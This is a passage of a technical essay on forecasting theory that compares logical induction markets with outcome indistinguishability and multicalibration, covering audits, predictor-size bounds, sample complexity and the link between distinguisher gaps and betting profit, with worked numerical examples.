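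Feedback would also remove the swings in the cluster example. If the first claim in each cluster settled before the market priced the second, everyone would know whether the rest were true. A market that had learned the pattern would make an error of 50 cents on the first claim in each cluster and almost none on the others. Its total error over the first six clusters, which contain 111,111 claims, would be at most $3.

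### When claims settle slowly

The seller of sevens can bet on every claim only if the claims settle quickly. Suppose instead that a new claim comes up every day at 15 cents, and the claim from day n settles on day 2^n. She could lose 85 cents on each open share, so if she is willing to lose only a dollar, she can have only one share open at a time.

| Sells a share on day | Claim settles on day | Claims she has to skip in between |
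|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 65,519 |
| 65,536 | a number with 19,729 digits | all but a few |

By day 65,536, she has completed four sales and earned an average of 20 cents in total. If she had sold a share of every claim up to then, her profit would eventually average about $3,277 in total. But 65,520 of those claims would still be open, and in a plausible world where they were all true she would be down about $55,700. Her possible losses would keep growing, so she would not exploit the market, even though each sale makes money on average.

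If the price stayed at 15 cents forever, the cautious seller would exploit the market, because she would make infinitely many sales at an average profit of 5 cents, provided that sevens are no more common among the claims she bets on than they are overall. The price must therefore change eventually, but it can stay at 15 cents for an extremely long time. In LIA, the copy of trader 5 with a budget of $3 is never worth more than $768. If this seller were that copy, the bound alone would allow 15,360 sales before the price had to change, and her fifth sale would not settle until a day whose number has 19,729 digits. She could speed this up by selling more shares as her money grew, and other traders might correct the price sooner.

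If working out the claim from day n takes 2^n steps, a schedule for these claims under the feedback theorem could be days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. The theorem then guarantees that the average error on the claims from those days converges, but it guarantees nothing about the error on the thousands of claims in between.

### Learning frequencies without feedback

Despite delays, the market still learns how often claims are true when no efficient method can tell the true ones from the false ones in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of claims pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true claims converges to p for every divergent weighting that an efficient program can build from the market's prices. This means no such program can pick out a group in which true claims are more common. If coin tosses determined which claims were true, the sequence would almost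 certainly meet this definition.

For an efficiently listed pseudorandom sequence of claims that the axioms prove or refute, the price of claim n on day n converges to p, the frequency of true claims. This is stronger than calibration and unbiasedness, which only limit averages. A market that alternated between 5 and 15 cents would have an average error of zero on claims that are true 10 percent of the time, but a trader could profit by buying at 5 cents and selling at 15.

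Like the seller above, the trader in the proof never has more than one open share in total, so she can lose at most a dollar on her open shares in any plausible world. If the price is above p by some margin ε infinitely often, she sells when it is that high. If it is infinitely often below p by that margin, she buys instead. By pseudorandomness, about a fraction p of the shares she trades pay out, so her profit on the settled shares grows in proportion to the number she has traded. She makes infinitely many trades because every open claim eventually settles and frees up her budget.

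The price of the claim that the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7 therefore tends to 10 cents, as n grows, on the day the claim comes up. It goes to $1 or $0 much later, when the digit is known. This assumes that sevens make up 10 percent of these digits and that no weighting can pick them out, which nobody has proved. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the demand for such probabilities back at least to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1967.

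The clusters are not pseudorandom in this sense, because the share of true claims never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the condition by applying it only to patient weightings. For a chosen schedule f, a weighting is patient if its total weight between day n and day f(n) never exceeds some constant C. A patient weighting cannot put a weight of 100,000 on the sixth cluster, so each cluster counts for a limited amount, as it does for a trader with a limited budget. If the digits are unpredictable, the weighted share of true claims then converges to one half. In that case, the theorem implies that the market's prices for the cluster claims tend to 50 cents, although the market would still look badly calibrated on most days.

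The frequency may also change from claim to claim. If odd-numbered claims were true 20 percent of the time and even-numbered claims 70 percent, with no other pattern an efficient method could use, their prices would tend to 20 and 70 cents respectively.

### The difference from weather forecasting

In a weather-style game, the forecaster sees each outcome before she makes the next forecast. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows how much this helps a predictor that uses the unbounded version of the oracle in bounded oracle induction to forecast a sequence of bits one at a time. For any computable way of weighting the forecasts by their size, the weighted average error converges to zero on every sequence, as long as the total weight W grows without limit. Kusum contrasts this result with recurring unbiasedness, where zero is only a limit point, and with the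 feedback theorem.

The proof in Kusum uses the same kind of bettor as the calibration proof for defensive forecasting, and its bound on the average error has the same form. But this bound depends on how long the description of the bettor's strategy is, whereas the earlier one depends on her starting capital. A long description affects the bound in much the same way as a small starting capital.

A logical inductor's prices must pass a wider range of checks than the forecasts of either of these forecasters. Defensive forecasting uses tests chosen beforehand, and multicalibration uses a chosen collection of groups. Kusum's weights depend only on the current forecast, while the weights in logical induction may depend on the date, the wording of the claim and every price so far. They include every weighting that an efficient program can generate.

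All of these results use fuzzy price intervals, so none of them protects someone who acts on a sharp threshold, like the person with the umbrella.

The main limitation of logical induction's guarantees is that they include no convergence rate. Defensive forecasting limits the error after any given number of forecasts. The logical induction criterion gives no such limit, even for claims that settle the next day, because it does not depend on the prices on any finite number of days. When Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market assigns the right probabilities "in a timely manner", they mean that the price of claim n is close to the right value on day n for all sufficiently large n, with no limit on how large n has to be.

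## Outcome indistinguishability: forecasts that no efficient test can tell from reality

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard for programs that estimate probabilities for individual people, such as a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years. The standard fixes a class of tests and a tolerance ε in advance, and no test in the class may detect a difference larger than ε between real outcomes and outcomes simulated from the forecasts. The logical induction criterion, by contrast, puts no limit on how long a market may misprice claims.

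Such a number is hard to interpret because each patient either survives or does not. If the program uses only her age and the shape of her tumour, we can count how many patients of the same type survived. If it uses her whole genome, she is the only patient of her type. We could suppose that each patient has a true probability of survival, but nobody can observe it, and we cannot even tell from the outcomes whether these probabilities are all 0 or 1. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask only that outcomes generated from the forecasts look like real ones.

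### The definition

Pick a case i at random from some population, such as a hospital's patients. Its real outcome y is 1 or 0. A predictor is a program that gives every case a probability, here p_i, and we produce a simulated outcome ŷ by tossing a coin that lands 1 with probability p_i. A distinguisher A is an algorithm that receives a case and an outcome and either accepts or rejects. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers if every A in the class satisfies

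|Pr[A accepts (i, y)] − Pr[A accepts (i, ŷ)]| ≤ ε.

The left side is the distinguishing gap. The definition assumes that the forecast does not itself change the outcome.

Suppose we pick one of the six days of alternating weather at random. The table shows how often three distinguishers accept the real weather and the weather simulated from each person's forecasts.

| The distinguisher accepts if | Real | Ann | Ben | Cara |
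|---|---|---|---|---|
| it rained | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| it rained and the day was odd | 50% | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| it rained on an odd day or stayed dry on an even one | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |

Ann's gaps are all zero. Ben, who forecast 0.5 every day, has no gap when the distinguisher doesn't use the date, but gaps of 25 and 50 percentage points when it does. Only Cara is miscalibrated, but her largest gap is 10 points, so she meets the standard for these distinguishers at ε = 0.1 and Ben does not.

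### Certain outcomes, forecast at one half

Ben's forecasts would have been the right ones if nobody could tell odd days from even ones. Dwork and colleagues describe a similar case, in which half of the patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient algorithm can guess a patient's fate noticeably better than a coin toss. A predictor that gives every patient a probability of one half is then outcome indistinguishable for all efficient distinguishers.

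To see why, suppose that some efficient distinguisher had a gap of 3 points. We could use it to guess a patient's fate by running it on her file twice, once with the outcome "survived" and once with the outcome "died". If it accepts only one of the two, we guess that outcome, and otherwise we toss a coin. This guess is right 53 percent of the time if the distinguisher accepts real outcomes more often than simulated ones. If it accepts them less often, the opposite guess is right 53 percent of the time. Either way, we could guess better than a coin toss, which we assumed was impossible. Much the same argument justifies a price of 50 cents for the claim that a digit of pi too remote to compute is even.

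Every forecast in this example differs from nature's probability by one half. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster can meet their standard with an incorrect model whose faults no efficient test can find. They compare this with pseudorandomness, the study of deterministic bits that efficient algorithms cannot tell from random ones. In their setting, random outcomes imitate a reality that may be deterministic.

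The strength of the standard depends on the class of distinguishers. If the class contained every distinguisher, however long it took to run, the largest gap would equal the average distance between the forecasts and nature's probabilities, so only forecasts close to those probabilities would pass.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a survival predictor. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either all real or all simulated, and tries to tell which. It may also have some access to the predictor.

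| Level | What the board can use besides the file and the outcome |
|---|---|
| No access | nothing |
| Sample access | the forecast for that patient |
| Query access (they call it oracle access) | the forecast for any patient it asks about |
| Code access | the program itself |

A board can detect much more when it sees the forecasts. Suppose that every patient's survival is a fair coin toss, and that the predictor gives each patient a forecast of 0 or 1 in no discernible pattern. The simulated outcomes look like coin tosses to a board with no access. If a board with sample access accepts whenever the outcome equals the forecast, it will accept every simulated outcome but only half of the real ones.

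With query access, the board can also ask about related patients. This helps because it can choose its questions after seeing the file. If it had to ask them all beforehand and could keep only a page of notes, a suitable board with sample access could do just as well, because the set of distinguishers could include one for each possible page of notes.

The board does not see nature's probabilities at any level. Dwork and colleagues consider a stricter standard, prediction indistinguishability, in which the outcomes are always real and the board must tell whether the attached probabilities come from nature or the predictor. One simple distinguisher accepts with probability 1 − |y − p|, where y is the outcome and p is the attached probability. In the example with two kinds of patient, nature's probabilities always match the outcomes, so the distinguisher always accepts them, but it accepts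 a forecast of one half only half the time. When nature's probabilities are near 0 or 1, a predictor must be close to them to pass this test. The standard would therefore require knowledge that an efficient forecaster cannot have.

### Groups and distinguishers

Two of the four levels are versions of existing fairness standards. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, illustrate the problem these standards address with the example of a lender whose program is wrong about 1 percent of the majority. The program also rejects everyone in a minority that makes up 10 percent of applicants, although 40 percent of that minority would repay. It is wrong about fewer than 5 percent of applicants overall, but about 40 percent of the minority.

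Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum studied two remedies in 2018. Both start from a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap.

- Multi-accuracy requires that, in every group, the average forecast be within α of the share of outcomes that are 1.
- Multicalibration requires that, among the members of a group who receive the forecast v, the share of outcomes that are 1 be within α of v. It makes an exception for forecasts that very few members of the group receive.

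We can turn a group into a distinguisher that accepts if the case belongs to the group and the outcome is 1. Its gap is the group's share of the population times the error in the group's average forecast. If the lender's program gives the minority a probability of zero, the error is 40 points and the gap is 4 points. A predictor with gaps of at most ε on these distinguishers is therefore multi-accurate, provided ε is small enough for the smallest group.

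We can also turn any distinguisher into two groups: the cases where it would accept the outcome 1, and the cases where it would accept the outcome 0. Its gap is at most the sum of the two groups' errors, each multiplied by the group's share of the population. So if the forecasts are accurate to within ε/2 in both groups, the gap is at most ε. For the distinguisher in the last row of the weather table, the groups are the odd days and the even days. Ben's average forecast is wrong by 50 points on each. Each group is half of the days, so the weighted sum is 50 points, which equals his gap.

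Sample access corresponds to multicalibration in the same way. We round the forecasts to a grid of m values and use a separate distinguisher for each group and each value, which accepts if the case is in the group, the forecast has that value and the outcome is 1. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a predictor as multicalibrated if, for each group, no one can tell the combination of group membership, forecast and real outcome from the same combination with a simulated outcome.

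These translations barely change how much computation the groups or distinguishers require, but they can change the tolerance a lot. For example, Dwork and colleagues' proof requires ε = 0.0001 to guarantee multicalibration with α = 0.1 on ten forecast values when the smallest group is a tenth of the population.

### Building a predictor by repeated audits

One algorithm constructs a predictor for all four levels. It starts by giving every case a probability of one half and then repeats the following steps.

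1. Measure each distinguisher's gap Δ, now with a sign: how often it accepts real outcomes minus how often it accepts simulated ones.
2. If no gap is larger than ε in either direction, stop.
3. Otherwise choose a distinguisher A with a larger gap and change every forecast p_i to p_i + (Δ/2)·(A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)), where A(i, 1) is 1 if A accepts case i with outcome 1, and 0 if not. Round any result outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end.

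When real outcomes pass A more often than simulated ones, the forecast rises in cases where A accepts only the outcome 1 and falls in cases where A accepts only the outcome 0. The table shows the result of starting with Ben's forecasts and using the distinguisher that accepts rain on odd days and dry weather on even days.

| Updates | Forecast, odd days | Forecast, even days | Gap | Mean squared error |
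|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

With ε = 0.05, the algorithm stops after four updates.

It always stops, because every update brings the forecasts closer to nature's probabilities. Write p*_i for nature's probability for case i, and d_i for A(i, 1) − A(i, 0). The gap Δ equals the average of (p*_i − p_i)·d_i over all cases. Adding (Δ/2)·d_i to each forecast therefore reduces the mean squared distance from p* by at least

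Δ² − Δ²/4 = ¾Δ²,

which is more than ¾ε². The distance is at most 1/4 at the start, since no probability is more than one half away from one half, and it can't fall below zero. There can therefore be at most 1/(3ε²) updates, or 33 if ε is 0.1. Nobody needs to know p* to run the algorithm. It appears only in the proof.

In each round, the algorithm gives distinguishers query or code access to the current predictor. This avoids the apparent circularity of building the final predictor from distinguishers that have access to that predictor. The proof still works because, whatever a distinguisher computes from the current predictor, its gap gives a direction in which to move towards p*.

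The distinguishers can use only the information in the files. If a hospital later adds genetic data, the old predictor may fail against distinguishers that use the new data. The hospital can then resume the algorithm from the old predictor, and the same argument limits how many times new data can force a substantial correction.

### How large the predictor becomes

Dwork and colleagues measure a program's size by the number of logic gates in an equivalent circuit. The notation O(x) means at most a constant times x. If each distinguisher has size s, the algorithm produces predictors of the following sizes.

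| Access | Size of the predictor |
|---|---|
| None, or sample access | O(s/ε²) |
| At most q queries for each case | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code, when the distinguishers' size may grow as a polynomial in the length of the code | s^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

When distinguishers have no access to the predictor, or only sample access, each update adds two copies of a distinguisher and a few gates for arithmetic. With ε = 0.1, the 33 updates give a predictor at most about 100 times as large as one distinguisher.

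A distinguisher with query access makes q queries to the current predictor, so each copy of the distinguisher must contain q copies of that predictor. Each update then multiplies the predictor's size by about 2q + 1. With ten queries and ε = 0.1, the bound on the predictor's size is about 10^44 times the size of a distinguisher.

With code access, a larger predictor has longer code, and the distinguishers may grow with it. If their size grows as the square of the code's length, each update roughly squares the predictor's size, and repeated squaring makes the bound doubly exponential in 1/ε². If their size grows no faster than roughly the square root of the code's length, they can use only a small part of the code, and the predictor's size is only of order s/ε⁴.

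None of these sizes depends on how complicated nature is. But with query access, the construction is useless when the tolerance is small, though a better construction may exist.

### Why some predictors must be large

Dwork and colleagues showed that a much better construction probably doesn't exist. Their proof uses cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Known methods for counting the k-point cliques in a network of n points take time that grows as n to a power proportional to k, and many computer scientists believe no method can avoid this.

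If we can already count smaller cliques, we can use them to count larger ones. For cliques of four points, we count the triangles among each point's neighbours, add up the results, and divide by 4, because each clique is counted once from each of its points. In a network of five points that are all connected, each point has four neighbours, which form four triangles. The total is 20, and dividing by 4 gives five cliques of four points.

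In the proof, each case consists of a network and a clique size. The outcome is a single bit computed from the number of cliques of that size, so nature is deterministic. Each clique size has one distinguisher.

The distinguisher for four-point cliques receives a network and an outcome. It queries the predictor about triangles in each point's neighbourhood, uses the answers to compute the number of four-point cliques, and accepts if the outcome matches that number. Real outcomes always match, so the predictor can keep the gap small only if its simulated outcomes nearly always match too. A predictor that passes must therefore be able to count four-point cliques. The distinguisher for five-point cliques can then use the predictor's answers about four-point cliques in the same way, and so on up to the largest size. None of these distinguishers could compute the count it checks without the predictor's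 help.

A predictor may still be wrong about a few networks, and a distinguisher might query exactly those. The distinguisher therefore replaces each query with queries about several random networks, whose answers together determine the original answer. It repeats this a few times and takes the majority answer.

Every distinguisher runs in about n³ steps, however large the cliques. If the largest cliques have k points and ε is 1/(100k), a predictor that passes needs almost as much time as counting k-point cliques directly, so its running time is n to a power that grows in proportion to 1/ε. The construction's exponent grows as 1/ε², so the upper and lower bounds do not match exactly. But if counting cliques is as hard as many believe, the lower bound rules out a general construction whose running time is a fixed polynomial in 1/ε and the running time of the distinguishers.

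A second lower bound needs only the weaker assumption that BPP differs from PSPACE. BPP is the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve using random choices, and PSPACE is the class that algorithms can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. Almost all computer scientists expect the two to differ. If they do, there are efficient distinguishers with query access that no efficient predictor can satisfy. The proof follows the same steps, with a PSPACE problem in place of cliques. The conclusion is also weaker, because nature's outcomes now take exponential time to compute and the tolerance ε must shrink as the cases get larger.

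Dwork and colleagues call this result surprising and potentially disturbing, because elsewhere in the theory of indistinguishability even a complicated original usually has an efficient imitation. They also use it to argue that auditors of risk scores, which American courts often use, should be able to query the program instead of only reading its past predictions. The theorem shows that queries can expose faults that an auditor with the same computing power would otherwise miss. But Dwork and colleagues designed the network cases for the proof, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the scores that courts use have such faults.

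### How much data the audits need

To measure the gaps of N distinguishers to within ε, the algorithm needs on the order of log(N)/ε² cases with known real outcomes. Each new predictor depends on the data used so far, so the simplest version takes a fresh batch for each update, which gives about log(N)/ε⁴ cases in total. Finding a distinguisher with a large gap can also take a long time, since for an arbitrary class probably no method is much faster than trying every distinguisher.

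Hu and colleagues replaced log(N) with the fat-shattering dimension of the class of distinguishers, which can be finite even if the class is infinite. Roughly, this dimension is the largest number of cases on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of high and low values, with a fixed margin between high and low. They also proved a matching lower bound.

The learner may need less data in the realizable setting, where it knows how the cases are distributed and has a list of predictors that includes the true one. Suppose every predictor on the list gives 0 to the first half of the cases and may give anything to the second half. The learner needs no data to satisfy distinguishers that look only at the first half, because every predictor on the list passes. To satisfy equally powerful distinguishers that look only at the second half, it must learn all the forecasts there. The data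 requirement therefore depends on the combination of predictors and distinguishers. Hu and colleagues also found that the learner can need far more data if the true predictor may be missing from the list and the goal is to do as well as the best one on it. In ordinary classification, by contrast, a single measure of complexity determines the data requirement in both settings.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly concerned multicalibration. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) gives a version for yes-or-no outcomes that divides the cases into O(1/ε) pieces and assigns every case in a piece the piece's true frequency. A distinguisher's gaps add up to at most ε over all the pieces. The circuit has size O(s/ε²) plus terms that depend only on ε, so this stronger guarantee needs a circuit about the same size as the 2020 construction's.

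The new lower bounds on data are less encouraging. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) studies an intermediate standard that requires correct averages in every group but calibration only overall. It credits Gibbs and Tibshirani with proving that any learner that outputs a deterministic predictor needs at least on the order of ε^(−5/2) cases, and it extends this bound to randomised predictors. Halving ε multiplies the bound by about 5.7, compared with 4 for measuring a single gap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses coding theory to prove its lower bound, constructing groups for which any multicalibrated predictor reveals a hidden message exactly. Recovering that message takes many cases.

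Groups also make sequential forecasting harder. Without groups, a forecaster can do slightly better than the T^(2/3) error that comes from rounding to a grid. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no such improvement is possible for multicalibration, apart from logarithmic factors, even when there are only on the order of log³T groups.

### Tests one wants to pass

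Theorists often use "test" and "distinguisher" interchangeably, but Dwork and colleagues distinguish between them. In the forecasting literature, a test examines a sequence of forecasts and outcomes, and the forecaster wants to pass it. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities should almost always pass, since otherwise failing would not show that the forecasts were bad. Calibration tests have this property.

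In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass any test of this kind. If a forecaster who gives the true probabilities would pass a test at least 95 percent of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then Sandroni's forecaster also passes at least 95 percent of the time, whatever nature does. The same holds for any other percentage. The forecaster must draw forecasts at random, because Dawid's adversary makes any deterministic forecaster fail a calibration test. The proof uses a minimax theorem and doesn't provide a way to compute the forecasts.

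A predictor passes a distinguisher's test if the distinguisher accepts its simulated outcomes about as often as real ones, so a much higher acceptance rate is also a failure. Suppose a distinguisher compares the repayment rates of two groups of borrowers and accepts with probability 1 minus the difference. If the real rates are 70 and 30 percent, it accepts the real outcomes 60 percent of the time. A predictor that gives everyone a 50 percent probability of repaying produces nearly equal simulated rates, so the distinguisher accepts its outcomes almost always. The predictor fails because the two acceptance rates differ by about 40 percentage points.

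Sandroni's theorem gives no useful guarantee here. The worst natural history for this "test", in which everyone in one group repays and nobody in the other does, passes with probability zero, so the theorem guarantees only that the forecaster passes with probability at least zero.

Dwork and colleagues proved that if all natural histories pass a family of tests with probability at least 1 − ε, then outcome indistinguishability with sample access is equivalent to prediction indistinguishability for those tests, except that the tolerance may triple. A forecaster's probabilities can therefore be far from nature's even when these tests cannot distinguish that forecaster from one who knows nature's probabilities.

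## Profit and distinguishability compared

A distinguisher's gap is the difference between how often it accepts real outcomes and how often it accepts simulated ones. This gap equals the average profit of a particular bettor, which connects outcome indistinguishability to the forecasting game. The connection to logical induction is only partial, because a trader there has to limit her losses and may wait forever for a claim to settle.

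### The gap as profit per claim

Perdomo and Recht prove the equality as a step in a lemma. Let f(x, p, y) be the probability that a distinguisher accepts, where x is what it knows about the claim, p is the forecast and y is the outcome. Since y is either 1 or 0,

f(x, p, y) = f(x, p, 0) + y·[f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0)].

A simulated outcome is 1 with probability p, so the distinguisher accepts it with probability

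f(x, p, 0) + p·[f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0)].

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

[f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0)]·(y − p).

In the forecasting game, this is the gain of a bettor who buys f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0) shares at price p. Averaged over many claims, the distinguisher's gap equals the bettor's profit per claim. Unlike the distinguisher, the bettor does not see the outcome, but she can work out how many shares to buy by running the distinguisher once with outcome 1 and once with outcome 0 and taking the difference.

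Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 10 percent to each of 1,000 claims, and 130 turn out to be true. Of the 100 claims about a certain program, 40 are true.

| The distinguisher accepts if the claim is | Real | Simulated | Gap | Matching bet | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 13% | 10% | 0.03 | buy a share of every claim | $30 |
| false | 87% | 90% | −0.03 | sell a share of every claim | −$30 |
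| true and about the program | 4% | 1% | 0.03 | buy a share of each claim about the program | $30 |
| about the program | 10% | 10% | 0 | none | $0 |

In the first row, the bettor spends $100 and collects $130. The profit is always 1,000 times the gap. The definition of outcome indistinguishability uses the absolute value of the gap, which corresponds to letting the bettor reverse her trades.

The first and third bettors make the same profit, but the third spends only $10. The gap measures profit per claim, regardless of how much money the bettor had to risk.

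We can also turn a bettor into a distinguisher if she never buys or sells more than one share of a claim. If she would buy 0.3 shares, the distinguisher accepts with probability 0.3 when the claim is true and never when it is false. If she would sell 0.3 shares, it accepts with probability 0.3 when the claim is false and never when it is true.

Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*. They distinguish two reasons for wanting calibration. Events should happen as often as forecast, and people who act on the forecasts should be able to estimate their losses accurately, as an insurer must to set a fair premium. For yes-or-no outcomes, the two requirements coincide under suitable choices of what to forecast and how to measure losses.

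### Outcomes that arrive one at a time

Perdomo and Recht use the identity to define outcome indistinguishability for a sequence of forecasts. A defensive forecaster keeps a list of tests Φ. After T rounds, the vector of her average errors on these tests has Euclidean norm at most M/√T, where M is the largest norm the vector of test values can have. If a distinguisher's stake is a weighted sum of her tests, its gap over the T rounds is at most M|v|/√T, where |v| is the norm of the vector of weights.

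With 25 tests whose values lie between −1 and 1, M is at most 5. After 10,000 rounds, a distinguisher whose stake equals one of the tests has a gap of at most 0.05. If its stake is the average of four tests, |v| is 1/2, so the gap is at most 0.025.

The original definition of outcome indistinguishability compares two probability distributions, but here the real outcomes are the single sequence that occurred. The bound holds even if Nature chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. The simulation replaces only the current outcome, so a distinguisher that uses the history always receives the real history.

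A trader's stakes must vary continuously with the forecast. Dawid's adversary makes the outcome 1 exactly when the forecast is below one half. Suppose a distinguisher accepts when the forecast is below one half and the outcome is 1, or when the forecast is at least one half and the outcome is 0. It accepts every real outcome and at most half of the simulated ones, so its gap is at least 0.5. The matching bettor buys when the forecast is below one half and sells otherwise, making at least 50 cents a round, but the continuity requirement rules out this jump from buying to selling.

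Dwork and colleagues allow distinguishers whose output can jump as the forecast changes, because in their setting outcomes do not depend on forecasts. If such a distinguisher detects a difference between real outcomes and outcomes drawn from the forecasts, their algorithm moves the forecasts closer to nature's probabilities, which do not change.

### From distinguishers to traders

Garrabrant and colleagues published no theorem about distinguishers, but we can translate one of their results. Their affine recurring unbiasedness theorem extends recurring unbiasedness to combinations of claims, in which each claim may have a positive or negative coefficient. Suppose the axioms prove or refute each claim in an efficiently listed sequence. Let S_n, between −1 and 1, be the number of shares of claim n that a trader wants on day n, where an efficient program writes the formula for S_n and the formula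 is continuous in the prices. If we take S_n as the coefficient of claim n, the theorem implies that the average of

S_i·(truth_i − price_i)

over the first n claims comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. By the identity, this average is a distinguisher's gap. So for every ε, an efficient distinguisher with continuous stakes has a gap below ε at infinitely many points in the sequence. If an efficient program can determine the truth of each claim before the next one comes up, the corresponding feedback theorem implies that the gap converges to zero. These two statements are inferences from the published theorems, and they are weaker than outcome indistinguishability, which would limit the gap at a given point.

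Continuity is one obstacle to a closer match between profit and distinguishability, because a market can't be protected against a trader whose trades jump as prices change. The limit on traders' losses is another. In the sequence of clusters that each depend on one remote digit, for example, a distinguisher that accepts true claims has a gap of 0.41 after six clusters, but no trader with limited losses can exploit that gap.

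Late settlement has a similar effect, because a distinguisher's gap counts every claim, including those a trader has to skip while her earlier bets are open.

The two standards also use different models of computation. A trader is a single program that must work every day. Dwork and colleagues measure distinguishers as circuits, and a circuit for cases of a given size may contain facts that nobody knows how to compute. Suppose a circuit contains the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi for every n up to 1,000, and the forecast for "this digit is a 7" is always 10 percent. If the circuit accepts when the outcome agrees with its stored digit, it accepts every real outcome. If one digit in ten is a 7, it accepts 82 percent of the simulated outcomes, so the gap between its acceptance rates is 0.18.

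A trader whose program contains the same digits makes about $180 on the first 1,000 claims. She then runs out of digits, so her profit is limited and she does not exploit the market. A family of circuits can have a new list of digits for every size, and a market that satisfies the logical induction criterion need not withstand such a family. A predictor built to satisfy these circuits could contain the digits too, since it is made from copies of the distinguishers.

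Neither standard implies the other. Suppose a market prices the claims that come up on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on at 10 cents, and all of them are true. After about a million claims, 20 of these have come up, and a trader who bought one share of each is $18 ahead. Averaged over all the claims, her profit is about $0.00002 per claim, far below any practical ε, so the forecasts pass as outcome indistinguishable. But her profit grows without bound, so she exploits the market if the claims settle soon enough for her to limit her risk.

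Conversely, a logical inductor may let a bettor make an average of 3 cents on each of its first billion claims. A predictor that made the same forecasts would fail outcome indistinguishability on those claims with ε = 0.02.

### The two standards point by point

The table compares the original definition, its sequential version and the logical induction criterion.

| | Outcome indistinguishability | Sequential version | Logical induction |
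|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | drawn from a fixed distribution | any sequence, even a hostile one | any sentences of the language |
| Error allowed | a gap of ε | a gap of order 1/√T after T rounds | any finite total loss |
| Relations between cases | none assumed | none assumed | logical connectives and published proofs |
| Outcomes | known for a sample of cases | known after every round | known once a proof appears, if ever |
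| What the tester may use | the file, the outcome and, at most, the predictor's code | the context, forecast and outcome | every price up to today |
| Response to the forecast | may jump | continuous | continuous |
| Size or speed of the forecaster | depends on ε and the distinguishers' access | slightly slower than the tests | slower than every efficient trader |

Outcome indistinguishability assumes a fixed distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how many more cases and how large a predictor a smaller ε requires. But the guarantee applies only to cases from that distribution. A predictor trained on one hospital's patients may fail at another hospital, and one trained on short computations may fail on long ones. A logical inductor's guarantee covers any efficiently listed sequence, including one that starts to behave differently after a billion claims, but only because there is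 no limit on how long the inductor may take to adjust.

A forecaster does not always need more computation than a distinguisher. For the patients whose outcomes no efficient algorithm can predict better than chance, a program that always forecasts one half is enough. The size bounds describe how large a forecaster may need to be when outcomes have structure that the distinguishers can detect. A logical inductor, by contrast, must always take longer than polynomial time, because some sentences refer to its own prices. Dwork and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that forecasts do not affect outcomes.

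A trader may also buy a share and sell it before the claim settles. The trader that forces prices to converge makes all its profit this way. A distinguisher judges a forecast only against an outcome, so it has no equivalent of resale.

### A hard deterministic sequence

Let claim n be that the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that a tenth of these claims are true and no efficient method can tell which. A predictor that always forecasts 10 percent is outcome indistinguishable for every efficient distinguisher, and a logical inductor's price for claim n on day n tends to 10 cents. Both standards therefore allow a probability that differs from the true answer by at least 10 percentage points on every claim.

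Logical induction and outcome indistinguishability treat small mistakes differently. If 10 percent of the claims are true and the forecasts alternate between 5 and 15 percent with no relation to the digits, a bettor who buys at 5 cents and sells at 15 makes an average of 5 cents a claim. The matching distinguisher has a gap of 0.05, so the forecasts pass outcome indistinguishability if ε is 0.1 and fail if it is 0.01. A logical inductor has to stop alternating eventually, but the logical induction criterion sets no deadline.

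A logical inductor's price also changes once the digit is known. A predictor in outcome indistinguishability is a fixed function from cases to probabilities, so its probability could change only if the result of the computation were added to the description of the case.

### Two contradictory claims at 60 cents

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 60 percent to "this digit is even" and 60 percent to "this digit is odd", for one remote digit after another. A trader who sells a share of each makes 20 cents per pair, and she exploits the market by repeating the trade.

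A distinguisher that accepts true claims also detects the mistake. Exactly half of the claims are true and the average forecast is 60 percent, so the distinguisher's gap is 0.1. This equals the trader's profit of 10 cents a claim.

The match is less simple if only some of the pairs are inconsistent. Consider 200 pairs of this kind, with prices as follows.

| Prices in the pair | Pairs | True claims priced at 60 cents | True claims priced at 20 cents |
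|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 cents | 100 | 100 of 200 | none priced at 20 |
| 60 and 20 cents | 100 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All pairs | 200 | 180 of 300 | 20 of 100 |

These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because 60 percent of the claims priced at 60 cents are true, as are 20 percent of those priced at 20 cents. A distinguisher that is given only the claim and its forecast can't detect a flaw if it has no other way to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

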